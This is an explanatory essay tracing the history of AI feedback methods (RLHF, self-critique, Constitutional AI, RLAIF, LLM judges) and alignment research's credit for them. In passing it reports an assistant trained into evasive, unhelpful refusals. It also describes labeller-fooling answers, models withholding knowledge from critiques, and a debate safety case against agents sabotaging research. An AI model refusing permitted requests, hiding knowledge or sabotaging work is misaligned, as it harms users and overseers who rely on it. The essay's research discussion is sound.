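# Where AI feedback methods came from, and how much credit alignment research deserves for their use in industry

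## The AI feedback methods and the question of where they came from

AI feedback is any judgement, critique or score that a language model gives on a model's output and that developers use to train or evaluate a model. A developer might have one model grade another's essays, point out errors in its summaries, or pick the better of two replies to a customer. People provided the feedback when companies first trained chatbots with it, but models now provide a large share. In *Lecture 7* of an online course on training language models, Lambert says modern training pipelines use model-written text at every stage, from writing the practice questions to checking the answers.

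AI feedback methods came out of at least two kinds of research. Some researchers wanted help supervising AI systems that might one day outperform their supervisors at the work being reviewed. Others wanted a faster way to rank chatbots and produce thousands of training examples, because doing either by hand was slow. Companies now draw on both kinds of research, and alignment researchers (people who study how to make AI systems do what their developers intend) can claim some of the credit. How much they can claim depends on what "credit" means and on how much anyone can learn about an idea's origins from papers and company statements.

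### The human jobs in RLHF

The methods all replace some piece of human labour in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In RLHF, people compare a model's answers, a second model learns to predict their choices, and the first model then trains to score well on those predictions. Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, describe how OpenAI used it to turn GPT-3, a plain text predictor, into InstructGPT, which follows instructions. They count three steps. Split up by who does the work, there are five:

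1. People write tasks. Most of OpenAI's prompts came from its customers, but few customers had been typing instructions at GPT-3, so to get started the company's contractors made up prompts themselves.
2. People write answers. The prompts for this step numbered about 13,000, and OpenAI fine-tuned GPT-3 (trained it further) to imitate the contractors' answers.
3. People compare answers. For another set of about 33,000 prompts, the model produced several answers each and contractors ranked them.
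4. A preference model learns the rankings. It gives any answer a score that predicts how much a labeller would like it.
5. The assistant practises on about 31,000 further prompts. The preference model scores each attempt, and a reinforcement learning algorithm shifts the assistant towards answers that score well, with a penalty for drifting too far from where it started.

The mathematics of the fourth step shows why a model could later take the labeller's place. Call the preference model's score $r$. For a prompt $x$, a preferred answer $y_w$ and a rejected answer $y_l$, training pushes down the quantity

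$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)\big)$$

where $\sigma$ squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The part after the logarithm is the estimated probability that the labeller picks $y_w$, so the loss is small when the winner scores well above the loser. Nothing in the formula depends on who, or what, did the picking.

RLHF worked very well. Labellers preferred the answers of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of GPT-3, a model over a hundred times its size. The last step of RLHF was also already automated, since the reward came from a model. *Constitutional AI* (Bai, Kadavath and colleagues, 2022), a paper from the AI company Anthropic, makes this point and adds that RLHF still typically uses tens of thousands of human labels.

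### Five methods and one prompt

In an example from Bai and colleagues that can illustrate every method, a user asks for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi. A model trained only to be helpful complies and recommends an invented app called VeryEasyHack. The next step depends on which human job a model takes over.

| Method | Job the model takes over | What it produces here | Where that goes |
|---|---|---|---|
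| Self-critique | The critique | A note that the advice invades the neighbour's privacy | To a human labeller, or back to the model |
| Constitutional AI, first stage | The critique and the answer | A rewritten reply that advises against the hack | Into a set of answers to imitate |
| Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) | The comparison, sometimes the reward | A probability that the refusal beats the app recommendation | Into a preference model |
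| LLM judging | The comparison or score | A written verdict for the refusal | Into a ranking of chatbots |
| Self-instruction | The task and its answer | A new request, say about securing a router, with a reply | Into a set of answers to imitate |

Self-critique makes finding faults a separate step, whereas in RLHF labellers do it in their heads while they rank. In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators*, Saunders, Yeh and colleagues (2022) trained OpenAI models to describe the faults in a summary. These critiques helped people catch flaws they would otherwise have missed, though people still made the final decision. Larger models could also use their own critiques to improve their summaries without a human reader.

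Constitutional AI builds on that second use. The developers wrote a short list of principles, the "constitution", had the model criticise and rewrite its replies according to them, and then fine-tuned a model on the rewritten replies. People still supply the principles and a few worked examples, but they don't have to write each refusal by hand.

The second stage of Constitutional AI is RLAIF, and people have confused the two because both names appear in the title of one paper. In RLAIF a model compares two answers. Bai and colleagues showed their labelling model the conversation, one principle, and two replies marked (A) and (B), followed by the words "The answer is:". They didn't have the model write anything, but measured the probability it gave each letter as the next word. Those probabilities, for example 0.1 and 0.9 (invented numbers), became a label for the preference model. *Reinforcement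 Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, describes the change as replacing the human probability $P_{\text{human}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$ of preferring the first answer with an AI proxy $P_{\text{AI}}(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x)$. The main concerns are then how closely the proxy matches human preferences and how its bias affects the downstream model.

In the Google paper *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues (2023) also tried training without a preference model. In their "direct" version, a language model rates each answer from 1 to 10 during training. The reward is the probability-weighted sum of the possible ratings, $\sum_{i=1}^{10} i\,P(i \mid y,x)$, rescaled. In ordinary RLAIF, the language model only supplies the comparisons used to train the preference model.

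LLM judging had a different aim. Zheng, Chiang and colleagues (2023), in *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena*, wanted to find out which chatbots people prefer. They gave GPT-4 a question and two chatbots' replies, and asked it for a short explanation and a verdict of A, B or a tie. They used the verdicts to calculate a win rate, not to train either chatbot.

Self-instruction comes at an earlier stage, before any user has asked anything. In *Self-Instruct*, Wang, Kordi and colleagues (2022) began with 175 tasks that they and their labmates had written. They showed GPT-3 eight tasks at a time, six written by people and two from earlier rounds, and had it write new tasks, then inputs and answers for them. Simple filters removed near-duplicates and malformed items, leaving 52,445 instructions with 82,439 worked examples. They then fine-tuned GPT-3 on this data. No model compares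 or scores anything in this process, and the quality of the data suffers for it. When one of the researchers checked 200 examples, the task, input and answer were all sound in only 54%.

In practice, a single project often combines these methods. Constitutional AI used 182,831 prompts meant to provoke harmful replies, and a model had written 140,335 of them from a few examples, which is also the first step of self-instruction. People still provided the labels for helpfulness.

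### The judge and the labeller

An LLM judge and an RLAIF labeller can run on nearly the same prompt, and differ mainly in what the developer does with the output. In their default prompt, Zheng and colleagues tell the model to act as an impartial judge, to weigh qualities such as accuracy and depth, to ignore the order and length of the replies, and to explain itself before giving a verdict. Lee and colleagues' labelling prompt has an introduction describing the task, sometimes a few solved examples, the two candidates, and an ending such as "Preferred Response=". They too got better labels when the model reasoned first. Both groups found that models favour a reply because of where it appears in the prompt, so both ran every pair a second time with the order reversed. Lee and colleagues averaged the two results, while Zheng and colleagues declared a tie if the verdicts disagreed.

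Some researchers have used one tool for both training and evaluation. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) built 13 simulated annotators by varying the model and the prompt. They used the annotators to label pairs of answers for training, and flipped a quarter of the labels at random to imitate human inconsistency. For evaluation, they used the same 13 annotators without the random flips to compute win rates.

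In *HRLAIF*, Li, Xiao and colleagues (2024) at the Chinese company Tencent took an instruction that another group had published for evaluating models and used it to label training data. Labelling a prompt with nine answers cost about ¥0.32, against roughly ¥150 for human annotators. The labels, which came from GPT-3.5, agreed with people 78% of the time on open questions but only 48% on multiple-choice ones, which is no better than chance. After training on them, the model won more head-to-head comparisons with human evaluators, yet the share of its answers that evaluators found satisfactory fell by 4.58%. Li and colleagues attributed this to better style and worse factual accuracy. Overlooking factual errors does more harm in labelling than in evaluation, where it would misrank some chatbots, because the next model is trained on the faulty labels.

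This overlap makes it hard to trace where a method came from. A company that reports using "a model to compare answers" could have got the idea from people who worry about superhuman AI or from people who run leaderboards, and the prompt will look much the same either way.

### Why oversight researchers wanted AI help

Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI systems whose work people cannot reliably check unaided. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) describes the target as systems that "potentially outperform us on most skills relevant to the task at hand". RLHF fails for such systems. For example, a labeller who cannot tell which of two proofs is correct will pick the one that looks correct, so the assistant will learn to write proofs that look correct whether or not they are.

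Help from AI seemed the natural solution because it could improve along with the systems being supervised. *The Superalignment of Superhuman Intelligence with Large Language Models* (2024) distinguishes between powerful models that can give the feedback themselves and strong critic models that can assist human annotators. Bowman and colleagues tested a simple form of assistance in which people worked through hard questions while chatting with an unreliable model. The participants did substantially better than the model alone and better than they did without it. *Foundational Challenges in Assuring Alignment and Safety of Large Language Models* (2024) objects to handing supervision over to AI entirely, because a model that is not reliably aligned may introduce hidden biases or be exploited by a more capable model.

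The word "scalable" is ambiguous here because the two research communities use it differently. Bowman and colleagues use it for supervision that keeps working as systems pass human ability. Zheng and colleagues call LLM judging scalable because human preferences are expensive to collect. Lambert, in *Synthetic Data & Distillation*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF, estimates that as of 2026 a human preference label costs a dollar or more, while one from a frontier model costs less than a cent. Some papers cover both meanings. Bai and colleagues, for example, list supervising very capable systems among their motives, along with efficiency and faster iteration.

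So a company that uses AI feedback to save money is using a method that oversight researchers worked on, but it hasn't solved their problem, which still looks far from solved. *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (Engels, 2025) models oversight as a contest between a weaker supervisor and a stronger system, and rates their skill on the Elo scale used in chess. When the system was rated 400 points above the supervisor, oversight had an estimated success rate of 51.7% in a debate game and below 14% in each of the three other games.

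### Priority, descent and counterfactual credit

"They invented it" can mean several things. Priority means having published a method first. Descent means that someone learned or adapted a later method from an earlier one. Counterfactual credit is how much later industry would have had a method, or how different the method would have been, without a given body of research.

Priority, descent and counterfactual credit can belong to different parties, as a hypothetical case shows. In January, a university lab publishes a way to have a model grade customer-service replies, but few people read it. In June, a start-up that has never heard of the lab develops the same method and releases the code, which a phone company copies to train its chatbot. The lab has priority, but the phone company's method descends from the start-up's. Without the start-up, the phone company would have got the method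 only a month later, because two other firms were about to release nearly identical code in July. But it would have waited two years without the vendor that, in May, began selling the first model good enough to grade anything. The vendor therefore deserves most of the counterfactual credit, even though it invented no grading method.

The hypothetical vendor is plausible. Lambert says LLMs became usable as judges with the jump from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4, and that earlier models were too unreliable to supervise data. If that is right, some of these methods had to wait for better models regardless of what had been published, and those models also made the methods easier for other people to find. Credit also depends on more than how long the methods would have been delayed without oversight research. A company might have had AI labels just as soon, but by asking only "which reply is better?" where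 Anthropic had written principles. Dividing credit among several contributions that were each necessary is a harder problem, and it can wait until after the history.

### What counts as evidence of descent

Priority is mostly a matter of looking up dates. Descent takes detective work, and all the available clues have weaknesses.

Constitutional AI and Self-Instruct both appeared in December 2022, so neither team can have built its method from the other's published paper. But the dates don't rule out informal influence, because ideas circulate in talks, drafts and conversations before publication. Zheng and colleagues tried LLM judging in a blog post before their paper, and they cite ten other works, concurrent or later, that also tried it.

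How well a citation shows where a method came from depends on where it appears in the paper. Ouyang and colleagues write in their methods section that they follow the procedure of two earlier papers, which is close to saying that their method came from those papers. Bai and colleagues cite Saunders and colleagues under related work, and call the methods there "very similar" to their own supervised stage. This shows that they knew of the work by the time they wrote theirs up, but not that they got the idea from it, since authors also cite out of courtesy or because a reviewer asked. A missing citation is even weaker evidence, because the authors may have thought the idea too obvious to need a source, or picked it up in conversation.

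People who move between projects carry ideas with them, and two people connect InstructGPT to *Constitutional AI*. InstructGPT was a project of OpenAI's Alignment team, and by the time the paper came out two of its authors had left, Amanda Askell for Anthropic and Paul Christiano for the Alignment Research Center, a non-profit. Askell is also an author of *Constitutional AI*, whose acknowledgements thank Christiano for discussions. The paper's unusually specific contribution statement names Jared Kaplan as the person who developed the main ideas, in discussion with Askell and two others, but it leaves open what Askell brought from OpenAI. Shared authorship alone may be little evidence of shared ideas, because many of the people listed on *Constitutional AI* built the computing infrastructure.

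Matching recipes are often poor evidence that one team borrowed from another. Any competent team would try reversing the order of two answers once it noticed that order mattered. Prompts may also resemble each other because they were adapted from the instruction sheet for human raters, which Lee and colleagues' more detailed prompt resembles. A match is much stronger evidence when the shared detail is arbitrary, such as an odd phrase or a threshold that nobody justifies.

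The remaining evidence is what the makers themselves say. Li and colleagues state that they adopted their labelling instruction from earlier work, and an admission like that in a description of methods is about the strongest evidence of this kind. General tributes in a launch announcement deserve less trust. People misremember where they got an idea, and companies have reasons both to advertise respectable origins and to keep quiet about a useful technique.

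The same secrecy limits what anyone can say about production. "Production" here means models that a company has deployed, to the extent that it has published how it trained them. InstructGPT qualifies because OpenAI's customers were using it. The experiments by Li and colleagues at Tencent and by Lee and colleagues at Google do not, even though company employees ran them, because they describe research, not how a product was trained. Lambert warns that published work on RLHF is separate from industry's "more opaque best practices", and that companies regard their human preference data as a major competitive advantage. The lack of a published account is therefore not evidence that a company does not use a method.

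## Self-critique before and outside Constitutional AI

Researchers proposed training models to find faults in other models' answers years before any language model could do it well. In 2018 they published three plans for supervising AI systems on tasks too hard for a person to judge alone. Each gives the human judge an AI assistant with a different job.

- **Debate.** In the plan by Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018), in *AI safety via debate*, two AI agents answer a question and take turns arguing before a human judge, who picks a winner. Each agent gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge hears objections they might have missed. If one agent recommends a holiday in Bali, for example, the other can point out that the judge's passport won't arrive in time.
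- **Amplification.** Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, have a person split a hard question into easier ones. Copies of the model answer those, and the person combines the results. The model then trains to give the combined answer directly, which makes it a better assistant in the next round.
- **Recursive reward modelling.** Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018), in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, use agents trained on easier tasks to help people evaluate harder ones. To train an AI novelist, a person might rely on assistants that summarise the plot and check the grammar. One agent could also propose how to divide up the evaluation while another criticises the proposal for what it leaves out.

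Debate comes closest to self-critique, and Irving and colleagues use complexity theory to explain what a critic adds. Write $H(q,x)$ for a judge's verdict that $x$ is a good answer to question $q$. A judge working alone can supervise a search for an answer they approve of, $\exists x\, H(q,x)$. If an opponent may raise an objection $y$, the winning answer has to survive every objection the opponent could find:

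$$\exists x\, \forall y\; H(q,x,y)$$

A single critique corresponds to this two-step version. More rounds allow objections to the objections, and in theory this could let a judge with modest computing power settle far harder questions. But all of this depends on lying being harder than refuting a lie, which Irving and colleagues present as something to test.

The early experiments involved no written criticism. In the debate experiment, agents took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier. This raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% when it saw six pixels. Christiano and colleagues tested amplification on five toy algorithmic problems, with a hard-coded program in place of the human. The 2018 papers were therefore the first to propose the purpose and a rough design of an AI critic, but they did not produce a working one.

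### OpenAI's summary critics

In June 2022, Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI published the experiment that the 2018 plans lacked. Their paper cites all three plans as earlier versions of the idea that AI can help people evaluate AI. Jan Leike, the first author of the recursive reward modelling paper, also co-wrote it.

Their models wrote short summaries of one aspect of a passage, such as a story's setting. Labellers wrote over 6,000 questions and summaries for more than 2,000 passages from short stories, Wikipedia and web articles. They also criticised the model's summaries, rewrote faulty ones, and judged whether the model's own critiques were helpful. One summary placed a story about "King Steve" in a medieval kingdom, and the critique pointed out that it was set in the video game Minecraft. The researchers trained the same model on all these tasks by imitation, without reinforcement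 learning, so that the critic could use whatever the summariser had learned.

They then asked labellers to find as many faults as possible in summaries written by the model, by people doing their best, and by people who had planted a subtle error. Labellers who saw eight critiques from the model, which they could accept, edit or ignore, found about 50% more faults than labellers working alone. The share of the model's own summaries in which labellers found any fault rose from 54% to 78%, and their average rating fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7.

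Labellers might have listed more faults with help only because they accepted bad suggestions. The planted errors provide a check, because the people who planted them knew what a careful reader should find. Labellers caught 27% of those errors alone and 45% with help, an increase of about two-thirds, although the paper's introduction gives it as 50%. The share of critiques that the summaries' writers considered valid hardly changed, from 73% without help to 71% with it.

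The critic made people more thorough, but most of the additional faults they found were minor, and the task was easy enough for people to do in about ten minutes. The result is therefore weak evidence about tasks that people can't judge at all, which oversight researchers care about most.

Saunders and colleagues also tested whether their models could explain every flaw they could detect. The models had learned to answer yes or no to whether a summary contained a flaw. The researchers sampled two summaries and kept the one that this yes-or-no score favoured. Separately, they had the model criticise both and kept the one whose critique a person judged less serious. The yes-or-no score picked better summaries, and its advantage did not shrink in larger models.

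This suggests that the models had relevant knowledge that they didn't put into words. A human supervisor would want that knowledge, since nobody can check an objection that the model leaves out. A less worrying explanation is that the models may have recognised individual labellers' writing styles and learned whose summaries tended to have faults, which would help them answer yes or no but give them nothing to write in a critique. The gap was also reversed on two of four artificial tasks, arithmetic and reading-comprehension questions.

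The rewriting experiments gave less support for critiques. Large models improved their summaries when they had a good critique to work from. But the researchers seemed to get better results by having the model rewrite the summary eight times without a critique and keeping the version it rated best. The same doubt about the value of critiques applies to the critique step in Constitutional AI.

### Critique and correction for other purposes

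Other researchers wanted models to find or fix their own mistakes for reasons that had little to do with superhuman AI. In March 2021, fifteen months before the OpenAI paper, Schick, Udupa and Schütze (2021), in *Self-Diagnosis and Self-Debiasing*, had language models check text for offensive content. They showed a model a sentence, asked "Does the above text contain a threat?", and compared the probabilities of the next word being "Yes" or "No":

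$$p(\text{threat}) = \frac{P(\text{Yes})}{P(\text{Yes})+P(\text{No})}$$

The largest model that Schick and colleagues tried agreed with an automated toxicity classifier 87.3% of the time, averaged over six kinds of offensive content, while the smallest did no better than chance. The largest model was a T5, and it was classifying sentences written by GPT-2 models, not its own output. Schick and colleagues then used the same knowledge to make a model's output less offensive. They ran the model a second time with a prefix stating that the text would contain, for example, a threat, and lowered the probability of any word that the prefix made more likely. The model never wrote a criticism, so in the terms of the OpenAI experiment, it detected problems without explaining them.

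Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI use the same ratio to score whether a summary has flaws, but they may not have taken it from Schick and colleagues. The OpenAI paper's related-work section doesn't mention self-diagnosis. Schick and colleagues also point to similar scoring in earlier work, including the GPT-3 paper, and the OpenAI researchers could easily have got it from there.

In *Ethical-Advice Taker* (Zhao, Khashabi and colleagues, 2021), people corrected the model. The researchers gave it a question that invited a stereotype and that it had no information to answer, such as whether an atheist or a Buddhist had sneaked across a border. They added a sentence explaining that judging someone's criminality by their religion is discrimination, and checked whether the model stopped favouring one answer. Without extra training, it mostly ignored the advice. After training on examples about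 religion, it followed similar advice about religion, did somewhat better on ethnicity, and barely improved on gender. Zhao and colleagues trace the idea to the "advice taker" that the computer scientist John McCarthy described around 1960, a hypothetical machine that would act on what it was told. Their method resembles a written constitution more than self-critique.

Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, had a model rewrite its answers in response to written feedback from people. They first tested whether models could follow such feedback by asking them to remove up to three named offensive words from a sentence. Only the largest GPT-3 and InstructGPT models (175 billion parameters) succeeded more than a negligible share of the time.

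Later methods revised drafts without a human in the loop. In *Generating Sequences by Learning to Self-Correct*, Welleck and colleagues (2022) trained a separate "corrector" to improve a first draft. They found that it helped even when it was much smaller than the model that wrote the draft. In *Self-Refine* (Madaan and colleagues, 2023), one model writes an answer, gives itself feedback and revises, using three prompts and no training. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) classes this as a way to get better answers by using more computing power when a user asks a question, and compares it to a person redrafting their work.

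*Reflexion* (2023) adds information from outside the model. An agent attempts a task, learns whether it succeeded, and writes a note about what went wrong to read before its next attempt. The researchers presented this as an alternative to reinforcement learning that needs less compute, and reported gains of 22 percentage points on one set of decision-making tasks, 20% on a set of reasoning questions, and up to 11% on a Python programming test.

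The table sorts these works by their connection to the 2018 oversight proposals.

| Work | Source of the criticism | Connection to the oversight proposals |
|---|---|---|
| Schick and colleagues, March 2021 | A model's yes or no | Parallel: cites none of the three |
| Zhao and colleagues, June 2021 | People | Parallel: cites none of the three, and credits McCarthy |
| Scheurer and colleagues, April 2022 | People | Unclear, but in contact with the OpenAI team |
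| Saunders and colleagues, June 2022 | A model | Descended: cites all three for the basic idea, and shares an author with one |
| Welleck and colleagues, November 2022 | A trained corrector, sometimes with outside feedback | Unclear |
| *Self-Refine*, March 2023 | The same model | Unclear |
| *Reflexion*, March 2023 | The same model, after learning whether it succeeded | Unclear |

Saunders and colleagues were in contact with Scheurer's group. They cite its paper and thank four of the six authors for discussions, and a follow-up to that paper, *Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (2023), cites the OpenAI paper. This record doesn't establish which group had which idea first.

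OpenAI's critic models may have influenced the last three entries, which all appeared later. But checking a draft and fixing it is such ordinary advice that several teams could have tried it independently as soon as they had a model that could follow it.

### CriticGPT

In 2024, OpenAI's scalable oversight team returned to critics, this time for work that the company needed people to check. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained a GPT-4 model called CriticGPT to review code written by ChatGPT. They name Saunders and colleagues' critics as its closest predecessor, and Leike is again an author.

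In one example, a user asks for a function that opens files only if they are inside a folder called "/safedir". ChatGPT's code checks whether the file's path starts with "/safedir". CriticGPT writes that an attacker could get past this check by giving another folder a similar name, and suggests a safer test.

Training a critic to find such bugs requires examples whose bugs are already known. Contractors therefore inserted subtle bugs into code that ChatGPT had written and described each one as if they had caught it in a review. The researchers asked them to make sure that an existing AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts. The contractors then ranked several critiques of the altered code. From there the process was ordinary RLHF, with critiques in place of answers.

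The researchers also added a search step. CriticGPT generated 28 candidate critiques for each piece of code, and the search kept the one with the highest value of

$$r(c) + \lambda\, n(c)$$

where $r(c)$ is the preference model's score for critique $c$, $n(c)$ is the number of passages it flags, and $\lambda$ sets how much to reward length. Raising $\lambda$ catches more real bugs but produces more false alarms.

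Reviewers preferred model-written critiques to human ones 63% of the time on errors that ChatGPT had made naturally, and more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs. The models also caught substantially more of the inserted bugs than the human critics did. The human critics were experienced contractors from the pool used to train ChatGPT, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique. McAleese and colleagues estimate that without the special training, a model would need roughly 30 times as much pre-training compute to catch as many inserted bugs, though they call this a naive extrapolation.

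CriticGPT reported nonexistent or trivial bugs much more often than contractors did, so people were still useful. Contractors who edited its critiques wrote more thorough reviews than contractors working alone, with fewer false alarms than CriticGPT alone.

The paper comes closest to describing use inside OpenAI when it reports a test on ChatGPT's training data. The researchers ran CriticGPT on a large share of the answers a contractor had rated "flawless", most of which had nothing to do with code. When CriticGPT reported a problem, they asked a person to look again, and in 24% of those cases the person agreed that the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When a second contractor re-rated "flawless" answers without a critique, only 6% got similarly poor ratings. The comparison favours CriticGPT somewhat, because the 24% comes only from answers it had flagged. Still, it found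 hundreds of errors in data that OpenAI's labelling process had passed.

The paper shows that CriticGPT worked on the company's production data, but it reports no ChatGPT model trained on labels made with CriticGPT's help, so it doesn't show that the critic affected a product. McAleese and colleagues say the ideal experiment would train one model on assisted labels and another on unassisted ones, but that this was too expensive. They assume that catching more bugs leads to better models, and concede that a critic could introduce consistent biases.

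They also suspect that one round of critique is much weaker than a full debate. Researchers are still developing debate as a safety method. *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl et al., 2025) outlines how a company might argue that an AI agent doing its research won't sabotage the work. The company would train the agent through debate and continue the training during deployment. The argument works only if an agent that debates well is mostly honest, and the paper lists problems that would have to be solved before the argument became convincing.

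### Whether alignment researchers invented self-critique

The dates don't support crediting alignment research with inventing self-critique as a whole. Schick and colleagues had published models that recognised faults in generated text before OpenAI published its critics. Saunders and colleagues themselves cite IBM's Project Debater, which could rebut a human opponent's arguments, and earlier work in which language models repaired security flaws in code.

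Alignment research has a much stronger claim to credit for critiques meant to help people judge AI answers. Alignment researchers proposed in 2018 that a model should point out flaws in AI answers for this purpose, which none of the language-processing papers above had. Explicit citations and a shared author connect that proposal to CriticGPT.

McAleese and colleagues make a similar distinction between scalable oversight, which tries to make a human judge more accurate, and "self-correction", which tries to improve the model's answer. They put Constitutional AI under self-correction, even though Anthropic's researchers also had oversight in mind. They add that self-correction has worked more clearly when the model gets outside information, as it does in *Reflexion*, than when it relies only on its own judgment.

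Larger models also help explain why so much of this work appeared between 2021 and 2023. Self-diagnosis failed in the smallest models. In Scheurer and colleagues' test, only the largest models could follow feedback, and at OpenAI, critiques did little to improve small models' summaries. Saunders and colleagues were surprised to find that InstructGPT wrote helpful critiques without training on their task. By then, anyone with access to a good instruction-following model could get a usable critique by asking for one. That weakens the case that companies needed oversight research to discover self-critique, although InstructGPT came from OpenAI's Alignment team.

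## Constitutional AI and reinforcement learning from AI feedback

In December 2022, six months after OpenAI published its summary critics, Bai and colleagues at Anthropic published a way to train an assistant to avoid harmful answers without the human labels of harmfulness used in RLHF. People wrote a short list of principles, and a model criticised, rewrote and compared answers using them. The researchers called the method "Constitutional AI" partly to emphasise that anyone who deploys an AI system chooses some principles for it, even if nobody writes them down.

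Bai and colleagues also wanted an assistant that would explain why when it refused a request. Anthropic's earlier assistant had learned to be evasive during RLHF, because the crowdworkers (people hired online for small tasks) who compared its answers had rewarded evasiveness. When a user asked how to steal from a grocery store, it replied only that it was sorry and wouldn't respond. After one objectionable question, it could keep giving evasive answers for the rest of the conversation.

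### Critique, revision and fine-tuning

The first stage starts from a model that Anthropic had trained by RLHF to be helpful, with no training to avoid harm.

1. The researchers give the model a prompt meant to provoke a harmful answer, and it usually obliges.
2. They draw one of 16 principles at random. Each principle is a pair of instructions, one asking for a critique of the answer and one for a rewrite. Many ask about harm in general. Others ask whether the answer would suit young children, or whether a sensitive friend or therapist might have given it.
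3. The model writes the critique and then the revision. The researchers draw another principle and repeat until they have four revisions per prompt.
4. They fine-tune a fresh pretrained model on the revisions from all four rounds, along with ordinary helpful answers so that it stays useful.

For the grocery store question, the helpful model's first answer recommended going at busy times and taking small things like candy and batteries. The first critique was that this encouraged theft, and the first revision advised against stealing and mentioned food banks. The second critique identified no problems. The third was that the answer should condemn theft more strongly. The fourth was that mentioning illegality might be too intense for young children, presumably because the researchers had sampled the principle about children. The final revision therefore did not mention the law.

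The first revision nearly always removed most of the harmful content, and later ones changed less. A preference model trained on human labels scored each successive revision higher for harmlessness and lower for helpfulness. Using more principles didn't improve the harmlessness scores, but Bai and colleagues still thought it worthwhile because varied principles produce varied answers, which give reinforcement learning a wider range of behavior to explore. They admit that they chose the principles ad hoc.

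### From a comparison to a reward

In the second stage, the fine-tuned model writes two answers to each harmful prompt, and a "feedback model" compares them. The feedback model is normally a plain pretrained model with a few solved examples in its prompt. It judges the answers using principles again drawn at random, this time from a separate set of 16. Under one principle, it should choose the answer closer to what Martin Luther King Jr. or Gandhi might say, and under another, it should avoid answers that are too preachy.

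Suppose the two answers respond to the earlier request for help hacking a neighbour's wifi. Answer (A) explains how people guess router passwords, and answer (B) declines and suggests asking the neighbour for access. The feedback model sees them as a multiple-choice question, with a principle asking which answer is less harmful, and the researchers read off the log probability of each option. If these are $\ell_A=-4.2$ and $\ell_B=-2.0$ (invented numbers), the probabilities are about 0.015 and 0.135. They don't add up to 1, because the model could also have continued in other ways, so the researchers divide by their sum:

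$$p_B=\frac{e^{\ell_B}}{e^{\ell_A}+e^{\ell_B}}=\frac{0.135}{0.015+0.135}\approx 0.90$$

Answer (B) gets 0.9 and answer (A) gets 0.1. This is a soft label, whereas a hard label would give 1 to the winner and 0 to the loser. The usual loss for training a preference model on a soft label counts both outcomes:

$$-0.9\log\sigma(r_B-r_A)-0.1\log\sigma(r_A-r_B)$$

The loss is lowest when $\sigma(r_B-r_A)=0.9$, so (B) scores about 2.2 points higher than (A). With a hard label, the loss would keep falling as the scores moved further apart, so the preference model would learn to make near-certain predictions even when the choice was close. Bai and colleagues got much better results with soft labels. They suspect this is because the feedback model's probabilities were fairly well calibrated, meaning that answers it gave a 90% chance were right about 90% of the time.

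The researchers also tried having the feedback model reason in writing (chain of thought) before it chose an answer. Once its reasoning favored one answer, it gave that answer a probability close to 1, and assistants trained on such labels gave more extreme responses. As a crude fix, the researchers forced every probability into the range from 0.4 to 0.6. A probability of 0.99, for example, became 0.6, which reduced the target gap between the two answers' scores from about 4.6 points to 0.4.

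The preference model was trained on these labels and on human comparisons of helpfulness. The rest of the process was ordinary RLHF. The table shows how much data each step used.

| Step | To make the assistant harmless | To keep it helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning | 182,831 prompts, with four revisions each | 135,296 prompts, with two answers each |
| Preference model | 182,831 comparisons by a model | 135,296 comparisons by people |
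| Reinforcement learning | 673,973 prompts | 609,596 prompts |

AI labels therefore made up 57% of the comparisons. The researchers used only AI labels for harmlessness because they wanted to show that these worked on their own, though they could have mixed human and AI labels for both helpfulness and harmlessness. Models also wrote about 86% of the prompts for reinforcement learning.

### How the assistants compared

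Before relying on AI labels, Bai and colleagues tested whether language models could pick the better of two answers. They used 438 comparisons that Anthropic's researchers had written and ranked. About half came from an earlier test on which models now scored well over 90%, so the researchers added 217 harder ones, mostly about subtle harms. With chain of thought, the largest model, which had 52 billion parameters, approached the accuracy of a preference model trained on several hundred thousand human labels, and the trend suggested that a larger model would match it. The test measures agreement with a small group at Anthropic, which is a reasonable standard for a company training its own assistant but a weak one for harmlessness in general.

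For the main test, crowdworkers chatted with the assistants and chose between two models' answers at each turn. They made 10,274 comparisons for helpfulness and 8,135 for harmlessness across 24 model versions. The researchers converted the choices into Elo scores, where a 100-point lead normally means winning about 64% of comparisons.

After the first stage alone, the constitutional assistant was less helpful than both RLHF assistants and more harmful than the one trained on human harmlessness labels. After the second stage, RLAIF, it scored as significantly more harmless than the assistant trained on those human labels, and it was less harmful at any given level of helpfulness. Adding chain of thought to the AI labelling made the constitutional assistant slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful.

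This result is weaker evidence for AI labels than it looks. Anthropic told the crowdworkers in this test to prefer a thoughtful refusal to an evasive one when both were equally harmless. It had collected its earlier human harmlessness labels without that instruction, and Bai and colleagues think those labels taught the RLHF assistant to be evasive. The RLHF assistant was therefore trained to a different standard from the one used to judge it. It also started reinforcement learning from a plain pretrained model, while the constitutional assistant started from the model fine-tuned on revisions. The experiment shows that Anthropic's new method beat its old one, but not how much of the improvement came from replacing human labellers with a model.

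With too much training under the new method, the assistant became harsh towards people who asked harmful questions, or told them that they were "valid, valued, and cared for". Rewriting the principles to discourage overreaction seemed to help.

### Whether the model needed to write critiques

Bai and colleagues also tried asking for revisions without critiques. They scored both kinds of revision with a 52-billion-parameter preference model trained on human harmlessness labels. Critiques helped small models but made no noticeable difference for large ones. The largest model's critiques were often inaccurate or overstated, but its revisions were still usually less harmful than the original responses. In their list of contributions, however, the researchers say without qualification that critiques improve harmlessness. They kept the critiques mainly because these might make the model's reasoning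 easier to inspect.

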